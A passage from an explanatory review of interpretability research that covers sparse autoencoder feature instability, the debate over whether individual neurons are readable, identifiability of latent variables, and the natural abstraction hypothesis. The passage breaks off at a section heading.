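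The three directions from the example above show why the penalty is necessary. The activation (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of the first two directions, so z = (1, 1, 0) reproduces it. But the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every entry of z doesn't change the result, and z = (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) reproduces the activation too. The penalty is 2α for the first z and 3.5α for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only two features. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and instead sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero.

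All of this assumes that each of the model's activations is a sum of a few features from a long list. The autoencoder will return such a sum even if the assumption is false.

### From features to labels

A trained autoencoder produces thousands of features that are numbered but not named. To label one, researchers collect passages of text in which it is active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To test these descriptions, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave a language model each description and 200 passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick out those that did. Across two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each, the average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. One feature that scored 0.94 responded to adverbs of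 frequency such as "often" and "sometimes".

The search doesn't start from human concepts, but it still depends on them for labels, which have to be phrases that people (or language models trained on their writing) would come up with. A low score may therefore mean that the feature is a meaningless by-product of training the autoencoder, or that it tracks something real that English has no short phrase for, like the pattern in the weave of knitwear. An unsupervised search has the best chance of revealing features of the second kind, but the score cannot distinguish them from the first.

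### Do the features belong to the model or to the method?

If a model has a definite set of features and autoencoders find them, then two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights.

Two dictionaries may list the same features in a different order, so the researchers first paired up the features. They used an algorithm that gives each feature in one dictionary its own partner in the other and makes the average similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees, which is close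 in a space where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

On one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, only 30 per cent of 131,000 features were shared between runs. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42 per cent of about 32,000 features were shared. After seven more runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

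Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. So any single run misses features that people would find sensible, and failing to find a worrying concept in one dictionary is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

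The 30 per cent figure depends heavily on the settings. Overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with the penalty described above than for TopK. Earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries from penalised autoencoders, found that more than 90 per cent of features in GPT-2 were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

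### Unstable features in stable regions

Gerasimov and colleagues studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights, and measured how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer.

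The unstable features contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers deleted features from the autoencoder's reconstruction, put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next word. Deleting stable features did considerably more harm, even though the researchers deleted four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. Labels for unstable features mentioned a substring (a piece of a word) in 39 per cent of cases, against 11 per cent for stable features, whose labels more often referred to phrases and grammatical roles.

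Individual unstable features did not reappear in other runs, but the region of activation space they occupied did. The unstable features effectively spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones, and the main directions computed from one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Similarly, two surveyors could divide the same flat field into plots, one along north-south lines and the other diagonally, and cover the same ground without any of their plots matching.

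To check that this could happen, the researchers generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features they had chosen. Eighty of these pointed in many different directions, and the other 20 were crowded into a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. When one does, the data and the training objective determine the plane but not the features inside it, which is a failure of identifiability.

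Training for longer does not solve the problem. With ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable and the curve had flattened. Changing the type of autoencoder helps, at a price:

| Type of autoencoder | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total amount | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
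| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The penalised version has almost no unstable features but reconstructs the activations least accurately. All three rows describe the same layer of the same model, so the share of "real" features one reports depends a good deal on which tool one uses.

### What happens in an untrained network

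In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to emotion. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

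Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control too. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the stable share of features collapsed, whereas for the trained GPT-2 it stayed large over a wide range of matching thresholds. The automatic labels didn't reveal this difference, since features of the random network could still get high scores. This may be because random weights preserve much of the structure already in text. For example, an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to percent signs in an untrained network if the signs reach the layer in recognisable form.

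A good label is therefore poor evidence that training gave the model a concept. Reappearance across runs is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because all 96 runs relied on the same assumption about what a feature is, which may distort every result in the same way.

### Splitting, absorption and concepts that are not directions

One distortion is feature splitting. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, a single feature often splits into several more specific ones, as if *dog* became *terrier*, *spaniel* and so on. The loss doesn't determine a correct dictionary size, so there is no correct level of detail either. Researchers have also broken features down further by training a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary, which suggests that the features are not basic units. Paulo and Belrose think feature discovery is best seen as a search for useful ways to divide activation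 space into categories, which can always be divided further.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that one feature responds to words that start with the letter L and another to the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but replacing them with a single feature lowers the sparsity penalty. If the two directions are perpendicular and each contributes 1, the penalty is 2α. A single feature that points halfway between them can produce the same sum with an entry of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41α. Training therefore tends to merge "starts with L" into the lion feature. The general feature then fails to activate on "lion" and some other words, though the model may represent their first letter normally. Anyone comparing this feature with the human concept would conclude that the model's version has strange exceptions, but the autoencoder created them. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption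 in the autoencoders they trained, though they caution that the existing test suits a different place in the network.

Some concepts take more than one direction to represent, such as the days of the week, which certain language models arrange in a circle. An autoencoder can only cover a circle with a handful of straight directions, and it could place them anywhere around it. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this may be one reason why runs disagree, since different seeds can lead to different approximations of the same curve.

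It can therefore be more informative to ask what a whole dictionary can express than whether it contains one particular feature. The entries of z are never negative, so the activations that a set of directions can produce, ignoring the constant b_dec, form a cone with its tip at the origin. Some researchers call this a concept cone. We can use it to compare a dictionary with concepts that people chose in advance, because the dictionary can express a named concept if the concept's direction lies inside the cone. For example, the cone formed by (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) contains (0.9, 0.3), which is 0.675 times the first direction plus 0.375 times the second, although neither matches it. The cone does not contain (0, 1), because producing it would take a negative amount of the first direction.

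The comparison is uninformative if the dictionary can express any concept. In the superposition example, the three directions already reach every point of the plane, so their "cone" contains every concept. Researchers also need to check how few features are needed to express the named concept, and whether changing those features changes the model's output.

### The return to neurons

Splitting, absorption and dependence on the seed are all problems with the second model. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers mostly never needed a second model, because the network's own neurons are readable. He helped gather the evidence that persuaded people otherwise. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a place in InceptionV1 where a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing *car*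 in a combination from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second case of the right kind. He attributes the behaviour of the neuron that responded to cats and cars to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about his essay.

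He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, of the kind other researchers introduced to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 per cent of them were, with the same model size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had many for particular kinds of car. If superposition were at work, each neuron in the smaller versions should instead have represented more unrelated things.

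This is strong evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features to share them, at least in this family of image models. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, since finding legible neurons in one model doesn't prove that a less legible model was never in superposition. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. He reports that they had expanded to cover reasonably related features.

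He calls this growth recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one thing, then also detects things related to it, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would call it polysemantic, but each step makes sense given the one before.

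Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. The neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. By contrast, when researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

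Cammarata attaches many caveats to the 90 per cent figure. It comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on what counts as a single job and how weak a response can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines, which may or may not count as the same job. He says he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

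### Looking at what a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still do the same thing each time. In the transformer models behind modern chatbots, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and a neuron's contribution is always its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, therefore examined what neurons add as well as what makes them fire.

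One neuron in a Llama model pushed the model towards the word "John" on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the Gospels whose answer was John. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention the name. When Shone and Dunlap sampled neurons while they were active, they found that about 1 per cent or fewer contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

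They found, however, that no single neuron holds a fact. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires altering many neurons. Most of these represent something related to the fact, so a person can still follow what the model is doing.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested neurons in a newer Qwen model. For every token, they silenced the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in the parts of the network that the model selects for that token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either one function or one that far outweighed the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random, and even a loose description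 such as "about Colorado" would separate most relevant passages from random ones. A stricter test involved predicting the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing a silenced neuron's activations with these predictions undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The case for neurons also has support beyond Goodfire and Anthropic. In January 2026, months before the essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. If so, the autoencoder loses its main advantage but still depends on the random seed.

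### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew some extravagant praise and sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and thinks the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

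Potts made his remark before the companion paper came out, and "hunch" now seems too harsh a word for the claim about individual neurons. Hilton's point still holds despite the new data. We can know the main function of 90 per cent of a model's neurons and still understand very little about how they produce an answer together. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that many neurons do act together. Cammarata himself accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

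The number of neurons involved also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the silencing experiment on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which fits the claim that neurons are sparse. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. An explanation of a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear label.

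Part of the dispute may arise because researchers are looking at different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that's right, the same model can have both readable neurons and overlapping directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, where neurons aren't available as a ready-made alternative to the autoencoders' features.

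A complete inventory of a model's concepts is still far off by either route. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to decompose models fully into understandable components, but this is no longer its priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

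### Readable and shared are different properties

Both sides of this dispute mostly ask whether people can read a model's parts, for example whether someone can describe a neuron well enough to predict when it will respond. Whether people share the model's concepts is a separate question, which depends on whether they group things the same way themselves.

The neuron for cats and cars shows the difference. If it detects a V shape, it is readable, and *V shape* is a human concept by Freiesleben's test, since people use it and can talk about it. But it isn't the concept *cat*. Someone who labelled the neuron "cat" after looking at a few dozen photographs of pets would be surprised when it responded to a car, and wrong to conclude that the model sorts animals as people do. The neuron for "John" is also readable from its output, but people don't put a password cracker and an evangelist in the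 same category. The neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" is readable mainly if one knows how it developed.

Readability also depends on how long a description one will accept. "Cat faces or car fronts" is clear and might predict the neuron's behaviour very well, but with enough uses of "or", one could describe almost any grouping in English. A high share of readable neurons is therefore stronger evidence of human concepts if the descriptions are short and people already used those categories before anyone looked inside the model.

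The standard way of scoring labels does little to distinguish *cat* from *V shape*, because it compares passages or pictures that activate a unit with others that don't, and both labels will usually fit the same examples. A more useful test would use images that only one label fits, such as a cat curled up with its ears hidden, the front of a car and a large letter V. If the neuron responds to the car and the letter but not to the cat, "cat" is the wrong name for it. An intervention would still be needed to show that later layers use the V shape.

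Differences between a model's units and human categories can make the units less useful as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons that seemed to respond to harmful text to detect it, without further training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on human-labelled examples. One likely reason is that a classifier can combine many neurons to match what people consider harmful, while a single neuron responds to whatever distinction was useful for predicting text.

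## Do the training data determine which hidden variables a model learns?

Different sets of distinctions may be equally useful for predicting the same data. Statisticians met this problem long before large neural networks existed, and they describe it in terms of latent (hidden) variables. If the data and the training objective allow only one set of latent variables, every model that trains successfully has to learn it. Otherwise, something else must explain why a model learns one set rather than another.

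### Grades of identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities always lead to different data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, enough tosses will reveal θ. But suppose a computer simulates each toss by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean and standard deviation of 1 give 84 per cent heads, and so do a mean and standard deviation of 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two cases.

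Researchers usually settle for less than full identifiability. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electric circuit, where the latent variables might be the temperature T and the current I. The table shows what a model could learn instead of T and I.

| Identifiable | The model might learn | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order and scale | 3I and −2T | Each learned number is one of the true variables in other units |
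| Up to a linear map | T + I and T − 2I | The information is all there, but each number mixes the variables |
| Not at all | T + I² and I, or any other reversible scramble | Even a linear probe may fail to find T |

In the middle case, a linear probe can read the temperature T perfectly, but nothing in the model indicates that T is a more real variable than T + I.

### Why some variables can be rotated

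Let s₁ and s₂ be independent variables that each follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables,

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

The probability density of the original pair is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Since u² + v² = s₁² + s₂², the density of u and v has exactly the same form, and they too are independent standard Gaussians. If s₁ is the size of an object and s₂ its brightness, then "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness" explain the data just as well, and so does the pair at any other angle.

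This freedom disappears if the variables are not Gaussian. Let s₁ and s₂ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The four possible points are the corners of a square, which the rotation moves to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0). The new variables u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, because v must be 0 whenever u is 1.41. Requiring independent variables therefore rules out u and v. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) gives the general result, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which is that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

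Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to undo linear mixtures. It assumes that the data are x = As, where s holds independent non-Gaussian variables and A is an unknown invertible matrix. It then looks for the combinations of the data that are least Gaussian. This works because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. In the example, u is 0 half the time and ±1.41 otherwise, so it has a peak in the middle, as a bell curve does. ICA recovers the original variables except for their order, sign and scale.

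### Curved mixtures and disentanglement

Photographs and texts are not linear mixtures of simple variables. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes a 1999 proof by Hyvärinen and Pajunen that, when the mixture can be nonlinear, assuming the hidden variables are independent is not enough to identify them, because one can construct independent variables from almost any data.

For example, two independent variables can describe people's heights and weights. The first is a person's percentile for height, and the second is their percentile for weight among people of exactly the same height. The second percentile is equally likely to take any value whatever the person's height, so the two are independent, and together they determine both measurements. Starting with the percentile for weight, and then using the percentile for height among people of the same weight, gives a different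 pair of variables that are also independent and reproduce the data perfectly. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses this construction to show that finding independent variables and finding the true ones are separate problems in the nonlinear case.

Machine-learning researchers hoped that networks could discover the separate factors behind a set of pictures, such as position, size and colour, and store each one in its own number. They called this disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that it is impossible without further assumptions. Two or more independent latent variables can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. A method trained only on the pictures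 can't distinguish the tangled variables from the original ones.

They also trained more than 12,000 models to find out how much this mattered in practice, combining six methods, seven sets of pictures, six strengths of the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and 50 random seeds. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and nobody could have picked out the good models without knowing the true factors. The theorem leaves open that real pictures have extra structure. An inductive bias could exploit that structure, but only if it matches how the pictures came about.

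### What restores a unique answer

One remedy is side information, such as the time at which each observation was made. In the example with two Gaussian variables, suppose s₁ has variance 4 and s₂ has variance 1 in the first half of a recording, and the reverse in the second half. Over the whole recording, u and v are uncorrelated. But their covariance is 1.5 in the first half and −1.5 in the second, so someone who knows which half each observation came from can rule out u and v as the hidden variables. The only linear combinations that are independent in both halves are s₁ and s₂ themselves, up to rescaling. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that side information of this kind can identify hidden variables even in nonlinear mixtures, provided the variables' distributions vary enough with it.

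Another remedy is to train on pairs. In contrastive learning, a network sees related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and learns to give them similar activations while keeping unrelated inputs apart. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, show that many such methods amount to assuming a distribution for the latent variables and training the network until its activations match it. They prove that a network that predicts its own next activation recovers the true variables up to a linear map and a constant shift, under three conditions:

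- The errors of the best possible prediction are Gaussian, as the training method assumes.
- The network gives different inputs different activations.
- The predictions cover the whole space of latent variables.

In a test with images of a moving dot, a linear readout of the trained network explained 94 per cent of the variance in the dot's position. Mikulasch and Zenke also reject the common explanation that contrastive learning works by maximising the information the two activations share. Any reversible scrambling of the activations preserves that information, so maximising it could not favour the true variables.

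Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, prove a result with an exact condition for canonical correlation analysis, which looks for functions of two views of the same thing whose values correlate as strongly as possible. Their proof requires the smallest correlation between the views to exceed the square of the largest. If two Gaussian latent variables correlate across the views at 0.9 and 0.7, the square of the first correlates at 0.9² = 0.81, so a method that can keep only two functions will keep the first variable and its square, and lose the second variable. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 would meet the condition, because 0.8² = 0.64. This condition would be hard to check for photographs. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, point out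 that the main condition of a similar theorem for contrastive learning is impossible to verify without already knowing the true variables.

Sparse structure can separate even Gaussian variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses which observations each variable affects, rather than how the variables are distributed. If the position of a cup affects three measurements and the position of a knife affects three others, there are six dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation of these two variables, changing either new variable moves both objects and so affects all six measurements, which makes twelve dependencies. If the variables are already known up to a rotation, choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers them up to order and sign.

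This method works if no two variables affect exactly the same set of measurements and their effects don't cancel out. The sets may overlap, so a lighting variable can affect every pixel. When Zheng and colleagues made two variables affect the same measurements, the method could not separate them, as the theory predicts. All their tests used simulated or rendered data.

### Next-token prediction

For language models, the next token may supply the extra information. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume, as *Concept Component Analysis* later did, that discrete concepts c generate both the text so far, x, and the next token, y. They prove that the activation f(x) just before the output is then approximately

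f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b.

Each cᵢ is one complete combination of values, such as "French, about sport, past tense". The bracket lists the log-probability of each combination given the text. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text.

The proof compares two expressions for the same probabilities. The model scores each token by the dot product of f(x) with a vector g(y) that belongs to the token, so for any two tokens

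f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x).

If the model predicts perfectly, the right-hand side equals its true value, which depends on the concepts. Every further token adds another linear equation, and once there are as many independent equations as f(x) has entries, only one f(x) satisfies them all. The remaining assumptions make the right-hand side approximately linear in the log-probabilities of the concepts. In full, the theorem needs the following:

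- Discrete concepts generated the text, and for someone who knows them, the text so far is no further help in predicting the next token.
- The model's predictions match the true probabilities, which in theory takes unlimited data and perfect training.
- The vectors g(y) point in enough different directions to supply the equations.
- The text and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
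- The probabilities of the concepts given one token differ little from those given another, and this stays true when one also knows the text.

If all this holds, it explains why so many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. Changing only a text's language, from English to French, would shift the activation in the same direction whatever the text was about.

Liu and colleagues tested this consequence on Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, using word pairs for 27 concepts such as male/female and singular/plural. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the activations of paired words and trained a linear classifier to separate them. Each classifier aligned with its own concept's difference vector much more closely than with the others. This also held when they used separate halves of the data for the two steps, with classifiers trained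 on shuffled labels as a baseline. The result fits the theorem, but the test is not demanding, because a classifier that separates two groups often points roughly from one group's average to the other's, regardless of what produced the groups.

Their check on the assumptions is less convincing. The theorem assumes that ε, the remaining doubt about the concepts, is close to 0, but their estimate was 0.75 even for texts near the favourable end of the range. They still consider the approximation error negligible, because it depends on |log ε| times a measure of how much the concept probabilities vary, and this product was never above 0.09. But the product is small only because ε is large. With an ε of 0.001, the same calculation would give values of up to 2. The estimate of ε isn't good evidence against the theorem either, since it treats the probabilities of 27 concepts that can occur together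 as if they had to add up to 100 per cent.

Even if the theorem holds, it gives only a mixture of concepts, and separating them means undoing A. When there are more concept values than entries in f(x), infinitely many solutions fit. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu and colleagues therefore assume that only a few concepts are present in any one text. They apply this assumption to probabilities rather than log-probabilities, because a log-probability of 0 means a concept is certainly present, whereas a 0 in a sparse autoencoder means a feature is absent. Their components correlated with the outputs of classifiers trained on labelled word pairs at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. Across 113 classification tasks with few training examples, their method also often did better than sparse autoencoders, but the difference was not statistically significant.

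### The same answer or the right answer?

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "identifiable". A representation is *statistically* identifiable if every successful training run learns the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is *structurally* identifiable if every run learns the variables that generated the data. One can test for statistical identifiability by training a model twice. Structural identifiability only makes sense if one assumes that true variables exist.

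Earlier theoretical work showed that perfect training determines a language model's activations just before the output, up to a linear map. Nelson and colleagues extend this result to the middle layers of many kinds of network. In those layers, the activations are determined up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error that stays small if the later layers do not stretch or squeeze distances much.

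They then tested whether ICA could remove the leftover rotation in real models. For two separately trained copies of Pythia 160M, the average mismatch was 21.9 per cent of the width of the activation space when they only matched up the entries, and 15.0 per cent after the best possible rotation, which they could find only by comparing the two copies directly. Running ICA on each copy separately reduced the mismatch to 20.2 per cent, about a quarter of the possible improvement. ICA achieved 40 per cent of the possible improvement for a pair of image classifiers and 59 per cent for the best pair of autoencoders. ICA could not have helped if the activations were perfectly Gaussian, so these models have some preferred axes that both runs share. Sparse autoencoders learn different features from different random seeds, but the underlying model may not be unstable in this way.

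The axes also seem to be useful. Nelson and colleagues used the activations of a model trained on microscope images of cells to detect whether someone had altered a particular gene, testing on batches of images that the classifier had not seen. For one gene, applying ICA to the rescaled activations raised the score from 0.724 to 0.749, where 0.5 is guessing, while a random rotation left it at 0.725. They attribute such gains to ICA separating biological differences from differences between batches. A biologist would still have to find out what each axis represents.

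### How recovery is scored

Researchers usually test claims that a model recovers the true variables on artificial data, where they know those variables. Joshi and colleagues show that the standard scores can be badly wrong. The mean correlation coefficient, a very common one, pairs each true variable with a different learned variable and averages the correlations. A model that learns 2s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + 2s₂ scores 0.89 if the true variables s₁ and s₂ are independent, but 0.99 if they correlate at 0.9, even though it mixes them in the same way.

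Noise can also score well, because the pairing picks the best matches from many candidates. In one test with half as many learned variables as examples, random numbers scored 0.83. Studies of language models often have more neurons than test sentences, which makes the problem worse. An encoder that kept only one variable out of ten also got a perfect score. Another measure is how much of the variance in the true variables a linear probe can explain. It was robust to noise, but it cannot distinguish T from a mixture of T and I.

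Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting a random representation's score. This baseline would also be useful for the 27 concepts, since Liu and colleagues evaluated sparse autoencoders by searching for the feature that best matched each concept.

### Whose variables generated the data?

The biggest problem is that Liu and colleagues' proof never uses their premise that the concepts that generate text are human-interpretable. If a text's topic is either sport or politics and its tone either cheerful or gloomy, we could describe the same four combinations by topic and an odd variable called *match*, which is 1 for cheerful sport and gloomy politics and 0 otherwise. The combinations and their probabilities are unchanged, so every assumption on the list above holds for topic and match if it holds for topic and tone. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to think that a model represents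 tone rather than match.

Even variables that people use can be ambiguous in this way. In the circuit, one could measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage, but only two of these can vary freely, because resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance. A model can therefore store just temperature and current without losing information, though storing voltage as well would not be an error. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

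Liu and colleagues also argue for the premise separately from the proof. They say that people use their own concepts when they write, so a model trained on text learns a compressed human picture of the world rather than the world itself. Image models don't get this help, because nobody has organised the pixels using human concepts. The argument is plausible for topic and tense, which writers choose. But text also reflects web page templates, typing errors and habits of style that the writers couldn't describe. Exact wording also affects which word comes next, since "New" makes "York" likely in texts on almost any topic. For the theorem to hold for real text, its latent variables must cover all of this, and many of them would not be human concepts.

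A theory that favours *tone* over *match* needs a condition that only *tone* meets. Researchers studying natural latents are trying to supply one.

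## Why might different learners be expected to share concepts?

A model that describes articles by topic and *match* makes exactly the same predictions as one that describes them by topic and tone, so no observation can show that either is wrong. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that this problem arises throughout science and language. In his best-known example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean *rabbit*, but it could also mean *undetached rabbit parts*, and pointing doesn't help because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine concluded that two translation manuals can fit everything the speakers ever say and still translate the same sentence in ways that aren't equivalent. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), a short account of these arguments, this means the sentence has no single fixed meaning.

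Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. This is surprising because there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort a hundred pictures into dogs and other things, and labelling five of the pictures still leaves 2⁹⁵. Babies must therefore have narrowed down the candidate meanings before they hear the word. One explanation is that they have the same kind of brain as the people who teach them. Another is that the world itself has only a few good candidates, in which case very different learners, including machines, should find them too.

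### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The second explanation is roughly the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction here is a short summary of a complicated system. Wentworth expects good summaries to exist because most details stop mattering at a distance. If balls bounce around in a box, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball will be. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so only they remain useful for prediction.

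The hypothesis combines three claims, and each could be false while the other two are true.

| Claim | How it could fail alone | Wentworth's proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| For most systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away | Most systems might be like a shuffled pack of cards, where later deals depend on the full order. People and computers would still describe the pack in the same way, card by card | Simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much information matters at a distance |
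| Many kinds of learner find about the same summaries | Temperature summarises a gas and people use it, but a powerful enough computer might track every molecule instead | Train models in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for these inside the models |
| People use these summaries in everyday thought and language | All capable learners might rely on some regularity in protein sequences that no biologist has a concept for | Check whether people recognise the summaries from the first test |

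Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) note in *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's work, that the hypothesis also needs the natural summaries to form a roughly discrete set. Someone could describe a turning gear by its speed ω and its temperature T, but also by aω + bT for any numbers a and b. If learners could choose freely among these mixtures, two learners would seldom choose the same one.

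### Natural latents

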